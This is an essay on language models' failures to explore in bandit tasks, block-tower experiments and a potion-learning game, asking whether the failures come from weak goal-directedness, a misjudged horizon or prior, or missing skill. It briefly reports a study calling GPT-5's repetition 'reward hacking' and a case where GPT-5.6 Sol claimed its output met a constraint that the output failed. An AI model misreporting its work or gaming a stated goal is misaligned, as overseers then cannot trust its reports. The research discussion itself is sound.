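# What language models' failures to explore imply about goal-directedness and risk from AI agents

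## What exploration is and how language models fall short of it

Exploration means taking an action for the information it yields, even if another action looks better now. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present information. Anyone who must choose repeatedly without knowing what the choices are worth has to trade one off against the other. A laboratory that can afford sixty tests can run them on new compounds or on the compound that did best last week, but using all sixty on either will usually give poor results. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1930s.

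Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face the same trade-off when they work as agents that run experiments, repair programs or search through documents. To turn a model into an agent, developers put it inside a harness, which is software that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Such agents often under-explore, meaning that they gather less information than would best serve the stated goal and settle on an option before they can know whether it is the best one.

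When a language model agent explores poorly, it may be unable to explore well, or it may be able to but not do so. The difference matters for how much AI systems could achieve without people directing them, and for how dangerous they might be.

### The bandit problem

The simplest setting for studying exploration is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent faces K options, and each option *a* has an average reward μ(*a*) that the agent does not know. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one option and sees only that option's reward. In the simplest version, every reward is either 1 or 0, so μ(*a*) is the probability of a 1. The goal is to maximize the total reward over all T rounds. T is the agent's interaction budget, the fixed number of actions it may take. It also sets the horizon, the number of remaining choices in which the agent can use what it learns. Theorists score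 an agent by its regret, which is the expected total reward from always picking the best option minus the expected total reward from the agent's actual picks.

Suppose option A gives 1 point with probability 0.6 and option B gives 1 point with probability 0.4. A greedy policy tries each option once, then always picks the one with the best average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A gives 0 on its first try and B gives 1, so the policy picks B next. B's early success keeps its average above zero however badly it does later, while A's average stays at zero because the policy no longer picks it. The policy therefore never returns to the better option, and over 100 rounds it scores about 20 points fewer on average than if it had always picked A. Trying each option more times at the start makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

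Two standard algorithms avoid the trap. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB) scores each option by its average plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of tries *n*, typically √(C/*n*) for some constant C, so a rarely tried option keeps a large bonus and eventually gets the highest score. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each option's average payoff, draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw, so it still picks an option with little evidence against it some of the time. In the example above, UCB with C = 1 goes back to A if B fails on its next two tries (A then scores 0 + 1 = 1, and B scores 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91). Thompson sampling has a one-in-six chance of picking A in the next round if its prior (what it believes before it sees data from the task) is uniform, meaning that it treats every average between 0 and 1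 as equally likely. For both algorithms the loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, while the greedy policy keeps losing at the same rate.

How much exploration is right depends heavily on the horizon. An agent with that uniform prior that has seen A fail once and B succeed once estimates their success rates at 1/3 and 2/3. If two rounds remain, the value of information from trying A again, which is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it, is zero, because even a success would raise the estimate for A only to 1/2, still below B's. If hundreds of rounds remain, the same agent should return to A once B starts to fail more often, because giving up a few points to check A could gain it 0.2 a round for the rest of the run. So an observer who sees an agent drop A after one failure cannot call it a mistake without knowing what horizon the agent was planning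 for.

### The experiments of 2024

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), by Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, tested three models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, on bandit problems. The main version had five options, of which one paid off with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The basic prompt told the model it was in a room with five coloured buttons, stated the number of rounds, set the goal of maximising total reward, and listed every earlier press with its payoff. The model had to learn from this text alone, with no further training.

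Krishnamurthy and colleagues then varied the prompt in five ways, with two versions of each, for a total of 32 designs. They presented the options as buttons or as advertisements, and either kept the wording neutral or hinted that the task called for exploration. They gave the history as a raw list or as a summary of how often each option had been chosen and its average payoff. They asked the model for one option or for a set of probabilities over all five, and for a bare answer or for step-by-step reasoning first. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4 was slow and expensive at the time, so they ran it on ten representative configurations, with ten runs of 100 rounds each.

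Total reward is a poor measure at that scale. GPT-4's median reward on the basic prompt was a little higher than UCB's, but the lucky runs made its score misleading. In some runs it found the best button early and stayed with it, and in the others it hardly ever pressed that button. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted "suffix failures", runs in which the model never picks the best option again after some early point. In twenty runs of 500 rounds each on the basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60%, and by then its reward had also fallen well behind UCB's.

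The 100-round runs show what each change to the prompt did.

| Policy or GPT-4 prompt | Runs that never pick the best option in the second half | Rounds spent on the option with the best average so far |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
| Greedy policy | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, reasoning only | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% | 99% |
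| GPT-4, hint only | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4, probabilities only | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 93% |
| GPT-4, the same with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |

With ten runs per prompt, the difference between five failures and seven isn't meaningful, but the larger contrasts are more interesting. On the basic prompt, GPT-4 locked in about as often as a greedy policy, yet it picked the button with the highest average so far in only half the rounds, so it was not simply following the averages. When the prompt supplied the averages and nothing else, GPT-4 picked that button in 99% of rounds and locked in just as badly. Asking for probabilities stopped the lock-in, but GPT-4 then spread its presses roughly equally over the buttons and never narrowed down to the good one.

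Only the last prompt in the table avoided both faults. It combined the hint, the summary and the reasoning with a reminder at the end of the message to think step by step, at temperature zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues checked it with forty longer runs of 200 rounds and found suffix failures in 3%, against 12% when they replaced the summary with the raw list. That is about one run against five, which by itself is weak evidence that the summary matters, though the press-by-press records of the two sets of runs look different. No prompt worked for GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, and Llama 2 did worst. On an easier problem, with four options and a gap of 0.5, most of the GPT-4 prompts did fine. A nearly greedy policy usually does well there too, so success on the easier problem is weak evidence of exploration.

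Smaller changes in wording also matter. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early versions of Google's Gemini. One told the model to maximise reward by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success, and the other told it to maximise reward by finding out which arm that was. The second prompt led to clearly better exploration. With it, GPT-4 performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling on two-armed problems with a gap of 0.4 or more, but it still did poorly at a gap of 0.2.

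Later models do much better on some tasks but still fail on others. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. But Karim and Keon (2026) found in *Explore or Confirm?* that five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, all made a worse final pick in a simulated laboratory campaign than a simple scripted rule did.

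### Capability and propensity

Krishnamurthy and colleagues drew two conclusions from their one success. GPT-4 can explore when given the right prompt, but it may fail wherever nobody can prepare such a neat summary, for instance when there are so many options that the agent tries each only once or twice. Whether GPT-4 "can explore" therefore depends on whether that includes exploring with a summary someone else prepared.

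Researchers who evaluate AI systems distinguish capability, what a model can do when it fully applies itself, from propensity, what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the model's level of capability, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* sets the steepness of the curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More capability therefore never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls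 at an upper limit, so success is likely only between the limits.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a one-half chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. Someone too averse to risk takes the $10, and someone reckless tries for the $500. Both do worse on average than someone who tries for the $30.

How much an agent explores behaves like a propensity that works best within a certain range. GPT-4 explored too little when it locked in on one button, and too much when it kept pressing all the buttons equally. But good exploration also takes skills for which more is always better, such as tracking averages accurately, noticing which option is still uncertain, or judging how little evidence one draw provides. An agent can do badly on a bandit problem because it explores the wrong amount or because it lacks these skills.

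The most important propensity here is goal-directedness, which Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measure it by comparing a model's performance with what it would achieve if it fully used the skills it has shown elsewhere. A weak model can therefore be fully goal-directed, and more so than a strong model that leaves some of its skills unused.

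### Three readings of the same behaviour

A model may under-explore because it pursues the goal only weakly, even though it has the skill to explore and understands the problem correctly. Everitt and colleagues favour a similar explanation for the models they tested in early 2025. Those models took fewer measurements of a block's height when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task.

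Too little exploration could also be a rational choice under a mistaken horizon or prior. The model then explores about as much as it should for the problem it assumes it has, but the actual problem is different. A model has little reason to gather information if it assumes that the exchange will end after a few turns or that the options' names are accurate. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explored roughly as UCB does when the options had random strings for names, and less when the names carried a meaning. When the label "Highest" was on the worst option, Qwen3-32B incurred 79% of the maximum possible loss, against 16% with random names. Trusting labels is usually sensible, but in this experiment they were unrelated to the payoffs.

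The remaining possibility is that the model lacks skill, which training may or may not supply. The model pursues the goal and understands the problem, but cannot work out where to look or what the results mean. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this explanation. Five recent models had to choose chemical and biological experiments. 92% of their written reasoning invoked exploration, but the experiments they chose clustered around candidates already in the prompt. The paper calls this a "competence gap", not a preference.

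These interpretations can all be true of the same model, and they can reinforce each other. The value of information is lower for an agent that is bad at interpreting noisy results, because it learns less from each one than a better statistician would. If getting each result takes time or other resources, the agent is then right to explore less. Its reluctance is rational and comes from a lack of skill, but from the outside it looks like indifference.

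Observers also can't tell these explanations apart by watching the model's choices. If GPT-4 gets a 0 from the best button and a 1 from another, and never presses the best one again, it may not care much about the total, it may be acting as though only a few rounds were left, or it may be treating one draw as proof. All three explanations predict the same presses. Human choices present the same problem. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider a walker who takes the long way round to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Their model infers preferences, beliefs and biases jointly, and a few observed actions are often consistent with several combinations.

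Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a stronger result. They split an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. For any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner with *p*(R) = π, namely the one that ignores R and always outputs π. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as a perfectly greedy planner paired with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent in fact does. More data does not help either, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows how the agent behaves in every situation. The observer also needs an assumption about what the agent wants or how it plans.

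Such assumptions are easier to support for language models than for people. The experimenter writes the goal into the prompt, can rerun the model with one line of the prompt changed, and can test the model's skills separately. Some researchers also examine the model's internal activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour, and tests whether information about the goal can be decoded from those activations.

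### What each reading predicts

If the readings agree about what a model does, they disagree about what would change it.

| Intervention | Weak pursuit of the goal | Mistaken horizon or prior | Lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge the model to try harder | Exploration rises towards what the model can do | Little change, unless the urging hints at a longer task | More actions perhaps, but no better choices |
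| State the budget and make exploration free | Free looks go unused | Exploration rises to about the right amount, unless a false prior makes looking seem pointless | The model uses the free looks, but places or interprets them badly |
| Supply summaries or tools | Small gain, from saved effort | Little change, unless they correct the false belief | Large gain, if the aid replaces the missing skill |
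| Test the sub-skill alone | Good alone, worse inside a larger task | Good alone, if the test makes the horizon plain and the labels neutral | Poor alone as well |
| Train the model | Gains that carry over to many tasks | Gains where the trained horizon and prior fit, errors elsewhere | Gains that are largest on tasks like the trained ones |

Each row works only if the intervention changes one cause and leaves the others alone, and few interventions do. A hint to explore both encourages the model and tells it what to do, so an improvement after the hint fits a lack of skill nearly as well as weak pursuit. Encouragement without instructions is a better test. Everitt and colleagues told a model to "really go for it", and this only partly helped. Testing sub-skills separately can also mislead, because a model may measure well and plan well but lack the skill of combining the two. It would then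 pass the separate tests, fail the combined one, and look unmotivated. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models have this skill, and they read the models' logs to check that the models had understood how the parts combined.

Experimenters learn more from giving models aids when they try several. Karim and Keon studied three models that kept re-testing old candidates. They first gave the models a running summary of the readings so far, which barely changed anything, so losing track of past readings was not the cause. They then gave them a list of untried candidates, which reduced the re-testing in all three.

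Training is probably the least useful of the five for distinguishing between causes, since it can change a model's drive, expectations and skill all at once. It can also raise the score by increasing exploitation. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that both imitation of expert play and reinforcement learning improved models on bandit problems, but its subtitle refers to an "emergent exploitation bias" in the trained models.

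The 2024 runs provide evidence on some of these cells. The prompt told GPT-4 how many rounds there were, and it still settled on one button. That counts against the simplest mistaken-horizon explanation, that the model was never told how long the task would last. But a model can ignore a number in its prompt, and knowing the number would not correct a false prior. The hint alone did not help, which is some evidence against weak pursuit. The summary alone did not help either, so poor arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4 seems to have needed the averages, a reason to look beyond them, and room to work out what followed, all together. That fits a lack of skill somewhat better than the other explanations, but ten runs per prompt are weak evidence. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also counted every press towards the total, so exploring always risked losing reward, and they did not separately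 test whether GPT-4 could judge how little a single draw proves.

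## Under-exploration read as weak pursuit of the goal

The main evidence that language models under-explore because they pursue the goal weakly comes from a 2025 study by Everitt and colleagues, which compares a model's score with an estimate of what it could have scored at full effort.

### Separating effort from skill

Their measure uses three average returns, where a return is the total reward from one attempt at a task. R is the return the model actually earns. R₀ is the return from choosing every action at random. R* is the highest return that any policy with the model's level of skill could earn. The goal-directedness score is then

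GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its skills and 0 if it does no better than chance. A negative score means it did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the testers underestimated its skills.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks. Random choices give towers of 15.0 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 16.2 cm, and its actual towers average 15.8 cm. Its score is (15.8 − 15.0) / (16.2 − 15.0) = 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67. A less skilled model that could reach only 15.8 cm at best would score 1 for the same towers.

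R* is hard to measure because nobody can observe the full effort of a model that is holding back. Everitt and colleagues worked it out from smaller tests. For the two-block tower, they first asked each model only to measure and report the height of one block, and they recorded the error in each answer. They then simulated a builder who makes the same errors. In each round, the simulation took a set of true block heights, added a random error from the model's record to each one, picked the two blocks with the largest resulting heights, and summed their true heights. The average over 10,000 rounds gave R*, and the average for two randomly chosen blocks gave R₀.

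Simulating longer tasks requires more of these records. For the task of dividing blocks between two towers, for example, the simulation also uses records of how many arrangements the model can generate, how accurately it works out the height of each, and how reliably it picks the best from a list.

### The block towers

The study covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a reading of an 8 cm block was often off by 0.8 cm or more. The prompt explained that measurements were noisy, that repeating them would help, and that the model could take as many as it wanted. Each model got 30 random versions of every task, with three, four and five blocks.

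Besides the two-block tower, the model had three tasks that involved dividing all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, it was told the heights and only had to find the best division. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its moves went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The third was the same as the second, except that the model wasn't told the heights.

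Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. Every model measured less when measuring was part of a larger task. Extra measurements did not lower the score, so measuring less is what we would expect from weak pursuit of the goal, unless the models were also trying to avoid writing more text.

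In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two equal towers from five blocks, and it measured each block only once. The readings were 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. No block was taller than 10 cm, so at least three readings were too high, one by more than 1.3 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would go ahead for now, and the towers it built were not the best possible.

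The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness in all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar in a separate test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks collapsed at a preset height and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this to suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This is reasonable evidence, but every test used the same world of blocks, and they say that establishing the property properly would take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

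These models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. Everitt and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length before answering, but those kept making up the environment's replies, so the results leave out the type of model that later became standard.

### How much a missing measurement costs

The number of measurements is a poor guide to effort. Every extra reading helps when the task is to find one block's height, but when it is to find the two tallest of four blocks, it's a waste to keep measuring one that is clearly short. In another of its runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times, and built the best possible tower. It averaged only 2.5 measurements per block, but most were of those two blocks. Everitt and colleagues accept that measuring less would be fine if the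 models still built the right towers. Most models didn't, so the heights of the towers are better evidence about effort than the number of measurements.

But the heights depend little on exploration. With three blocks, a builder who knows every block's height exactly averages 16.25 cm, only 1.25 cm better than chance. By a rough calculation, a builder who measures each block once and trusts the readings gets more than four-fifths of that gain. A model can therefore score above 0.8 with hardly any exploration, and it loses little by stopping after one reading per block.

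*GDM paper*, a short online commentary on the study (GDM is Google DeepMind, where most of the study's authors work), makes the related argument that scores are too close to the ceiling to show whether later models are more goal-directed. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. I think the argument is right about these tasks, though the same formula could leave more room for higher scores on harder ones. As the commentary also points out, the method only works for tasks that split cleanly into parts and whose result testers can calculate from performance on those parts, but much real research doesn't fit that description.

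A model's score can also be too high, because R* depends on how well the model measured when measuring was its only task. If it didn't make a full effort then, R* is too low, which raises the score. Models with low scores did tend to take fewer readings in the measuring task as well, so their real shortfall may be larger than the study found. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that a small task demands less goal-directedness than a large one, and their data only partly support this.

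### Encouragement and effort settings

Everitt and colleagues tried their appeal to "really go for it" on only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the two-block tower. The appeal improved the model's performance, and telling the model that its answer didn't matter worsened it. Both effects were clearest with five blocks, where the gap between random and perfect building is twice as wide as with three.

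The improvement is more informative than the decline. A model that does worse after its user tells it not to bother may just be following instructions, but if encouragement alone improves its performance, it was performing below its ability before. Even with encouragement, the model still did far worse than its skill at measuring allowed. Either a line of encouragement is a weak way to motivate a model, or most of the shortfall has some other cause.

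Users of current models have a more direct control, a setting for how much effort the model puts into reasoning. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that at higher settings agents can spend less of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from information they already have, and more on looking things up, interpreting the results and checking. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) sorted agents' behaviour into ten groups and found that changing the setting had the largest effect on evaluation, which includes checking.

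The same model gathers and checks more information when a user turns up the effort setting, which suggests that it was doing less than it could at lower settings. That looks more like a propensity than a missing skill. However, higher settings also give the model more computation, which can raise its skill, and a model that looks up little at a low setting may be doing what the setting is for. Extra effort also doesn't always help. On one task that involved inserting a piece of DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort setting that its output met a numerical constraint, but that output failed the task's automatic check, while the output from the low-effort run passed.

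### Missing skills and competing aims

The separate tests don't measure the skill of combining the steps, so the GD score counts any lack of that skill as a lack of effort. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes how agents go wrong in tasks nested inside larger tasks. An agent may turn the larger goal into the wrong local target, miss or drop information it needs, let an obstacle displace the original goal, or skip checking its work. The paper treats avoiding each of these errors as a capability. A model that sets out to get a height for every block, when it needed to find out which blocks were tallest, has chosen the wrong local target and will stop after measuring each block once, however strongly it pursues the goal of a tall tower.

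Everitt and colleagues reply that the logs show models nearly always had the right idea, which was to measure first and then compare ways of stacking. In the tasks with two towers, though, some models needed a nudge to realise that their first arrangement might not be the best. The run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure more, and then didn't, also seems to support Everitt and colleagues, because a model that lacked the idea probably wouldn't have written it down. I wouldn't put much weight on that run, because Akke and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can write the right sentence without being able to act on it.

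Models often do worse when they have a lot of text to keep track of, so Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the length of the exchange was the problem. They led the Gemini models through the whole job in one conversation, asking for each block's height in turn and then for the tower. The models generally did better than when they organised the job themselves, so length was not the main problem, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. But these instructions also relieved the models of deciding when to measure and when to move on, and they would have improved in the same way if they were bad at making that decision.

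*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* avoided this difficulty by removing exploration from its task. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid that it could see in full. When agents could see only part of a grid, even leading models kept revisiting the same places, and the researchers found it hard to tell weak capability from weak goal-directedness.

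Models may also have aims that the prompt doesn't mention. Developers often train them to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model with those aims has a reason to stop measuring. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. They add that people and animals also always trade off a stated goal against background ones, such as saving energy.

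That is a fair defence of the measurement, but it changes what a low score means. A model that measures too little because it is trying to keep its answers short has two goals, and the experimenter is scoring only one of them, so the model isn't weakly goal-directed in general. It could explore much more if a developer stopped rewarding short answers, even with no change in skill. The score also doesn't show how hard the model would work for a goal it acquired in training.

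### Weak or short-sighted

An agent can pursue a goal strongly and still look only one step ahead, as a greedy policy does. An agent indifferent to the goal would have no reason to favor the button with the highest average reward. GPT-4 chose that button in 99% of rounds once its prompt listed the averages, so it was at least using them consistently.

A greedy model's GD score depends on whether the testers count planning ahead among its skills. If they do, R* is the return of a far-sighted policy and the model scores low. If they don't, R* is the return of a greedy policy and the model scores 1. To decide which R* to use, the testers need a separate test of whether the model can plan ahead.

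*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) deals with experimenters who may have to build something before they can run the experiment that matters. Building brings no immediate reward, and its predictable outcome makes it look uninformative. A planner that only counts what happens within a few steps therefore gives it no value. Stronger motivation would not help, because multiplying every reward by ten would leave the planner's ranking of the options unchanged.

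The block experiments contain some hints of short-sightedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash stacked blocks as well at the end of a larger task as they did when stacking was the whole task, but their measuring, which comes first, got worse. A model that pursued the goal weakly should do worse at every stage. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether models become less impatient near the end of a task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o stacked almost perfectly in isolation, but no better than the others when stacking was part of a larger task. A general lack of effort, or trouble combining steps, fits their results better than short-sightedness does.

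A better test would vary the number of choices remaining. A short-sighted model should explore the same amount regardless. A model that plans well but cares little about the reward should explore more when more choices remain, because it still prefers a larger reward to a smaller one, if only slightly.

### When nobody sets the goal

All of these experiments gave the model a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when they have to choose one. It compares five models with 175 people in a game about brewing six potions, each with a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. After 12 practice trials, players had 144 trials in which they could pick any potion, try a recipe and see whether it worked. They then took a surprise test on all six potions. Nobody had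 told the players to learn every recipe, and the people got no extra pay or course credit for doing so.

| Player | Correct recipes in the free trials | Correct recipes in the surprise test | Trials that repeat the previous potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
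| Centaur (trained on psychology experiments) | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked, usually an easy one, and brewed it repeatedly. Its median score on the test was 17%, which is what a player who knows one recipe out of six gets. People tried more potions, failed more often, and ended up knowing most of the recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all of them.

GPT-5 ran at its minimal effort setting, which might explain some of this. But asking it to reason step by step raised its test score only to 32%, and it repeated potions even more. The newer GPT-5.4 played the original version of the game through a web browser, at medium effort, and scored 18%. It often repeated both the potion and the ingredients whether or not they had worked, which is worse than settling for a recipe that succeeds.

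Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as "reward hacking", which seems harsh to me. The prompt described a game about creating potions, and GPT-5 created many potions. It lacked the habit of finding things out when no stated goal requires it. Most people in the experiment had that habit, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro, so not all language models lack it. The experiment is weak evidence about how hard a model pursues a goal that someone has given it.

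Whether GPT-5 did well depends on how the goal is described. It did better than people if the goal was to fill the flask, but the same choices were poor if the goal was to learn the recipes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make this a general objection. They argue that an observer can't easily distinguish an agent that wants to win a tennis match from one that wants to win it by a certain margin, and that any goal has similar variants. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that measuring it only shows how well a formal model fits the system. They credit Everitt and colleagues with separating willingness from ability, which earlier definitions had conflated.

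The objection is weaker when the experimenter sets the goal and measures the result in centimetres. Even then, a model might take "build the tallest tower" to mean "build a tall tower without going to much trouble", and its transcripts would look much like those of a model that understood the goal but pursued it weakly.

A second experiment by Molinaro and colleagues gives a reason to doubt persistence as a sign of goal-directedness. Players filled nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind of animal per net. Changing to another animal meant losing the current catch, but the offers shifted so much that changing was often worthwhile. People held on to their first choice for too long, and GPT-5 held on even longer and filled slightly fewer nets (36.7 on average, against 38.6). Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. A tester who only counted how often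 such a model kept going would think it determined, even though it was neglecting better offers and therefore the goal of filling as many nets as possible.

### Whether there is an agent at all

The weak-pursuit reading assumes that the model is pursuing something. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think this is the wrong way to view large models. They compare these models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A language model summarises an enormous body of human text and can rearrange it in new ways, whereas an agent acts in a changing world, builds and revises models of it as evidence comes in, and comes up with new goals. They say that an artificial system could do all this in principle, but that existing ones are very far from it and scaling up language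 models will not get them there.

If they are right, "weak pursuit" is a misleading name for under-exploration, because the models aren't pursuing the goal at all. They expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Poor exploration fits this well, since the point of exploring is to learn something about the current situation that no existing text contains. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that language models are not optimizers, even though optimizers adjust the models' parameters during training.

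Gopnik has said that exploration would change her mind. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she said that a system would be closer to a two-year-old's kind of intelligence if it could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result. Evidence on exploration therefore directly tests her view.

The GD score doesn't depend on the answer, because it is a ratio of returns that a tester can calculate without deciding whether the system wants anything. But some results are hard to fit with the idea that models only summarise and rearrange. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a fairly small model had to fetch a key to open a door on its way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned recipes that nobody had asked it to. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly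 all levels of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. That last result is close to what Gopnik asked for, though the world was a simulation.

Other results are easier to explain on Farrell and colleagues' view. When the grid contained a key but no door, the same model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Keys usually matter in stories and games, and the model seems to have followed that pattern even though nothing in the task called for it. Recent models also did worse than a scripted rule in Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory, which suggests that good exploration in games doesn't carry over to every setting.

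The evidence from 2026 makes it hard to maintain that language models are very far from exploring and learning from what they find. But it could still be true that they explore well mainly where their training has given them patterns to follow. Researchers could test this by changing the rules of a task until they no longer resemble anything people have written about, and seeing whether the model still looks in the right places.

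## Under-exploration read as a rational choice under a mistaken horizon or prior

If an agent explores too little only because it misjudges the horizon or starts from a mistaken prior, correcting that mistake should be enough to make it explore more.

### When trying something new pays

Suppose an agent knows that option A yields 1 point with probability 0.6. It knows only that option B's probability of yielding a point is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. B yields 0.5 points on average, so trying it once loses 0.1 points in expectation compared with A. If B fails, which happens half the time, the agent lowers its estimate for B to 1/3 and returns to A. If B succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3, and by staying with B the agent gains an expected 2/3 − 0.6, or about 0.067 points, in every later round. On average, the trial therefore adds 0.5 × (2/3 − 0.6) = 1/30 of a point per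 later round. Over T rounds in total, trying B first gains an expected (T − 1)/30 − 0.1 points compared with always choosing A.

This formula assumes that the agent commits after one trial. An agent that can still switch does slightly better, because it can return to A if B starts to fail. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) describes the method for such cases, which scores each choice by its immediate reward plus the expected later rewards.

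| Rounds in total | Gain from trying B, then committing | Gain from trying B, free to switch back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
| 3 | −0.033 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.033 |
| 5 | +0.033 | +0.087 |

An agent that expects three rounds is therefore right not to try B. If there are actually a hundred rounds, it loses several points, but only because it was wrong about the number.

The value of information also has a ceiling. An agent that learned B's exact probability would gain 0.08 points per later round on average. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) uses this kind of ceiling, the expected value of perfect information, to decide when a search should end. Stopping is certainly right if even perfect information would be worth less than the resources needed to get it. With one later round, a trial that revealed B's probability exactly would gain 0.08 points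 on average but lose 0.1, so the trial is not worth making.

A strong prior lowers the most that exploring can be worth. Suppose the agent is as sure that B succeeds half the time as if it had seen nine successes and nine failures. One more success would raise its estimate only to 0.52, and B would have to succeed six times in a row before the agent preferred it to A. Under this prior, knowing B's exact probability of success would be worth only about 0.01 points a round.

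Hidden penalties and discounting also make exploration less worthwhile. If the agent loses another 0.1 points by trying something unfamiliar, perhaps because it has to write a longer explanation, the committing agent needs seven rounds instead of four to break even. If it weights each round less than three-quarters as much as the one before, the trial is never worthwhile, even in an endless task. Milder discounting can have the same effect when a single observation reveals little. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared two planning programs, one of which placed extra value on information. At a discount factor of 0.9, both made about two observations in a bandit task and behaved identically. At 0.99, the information-seeking program succeeded 22 percentage points more often.

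### Where a model could get such beliefs

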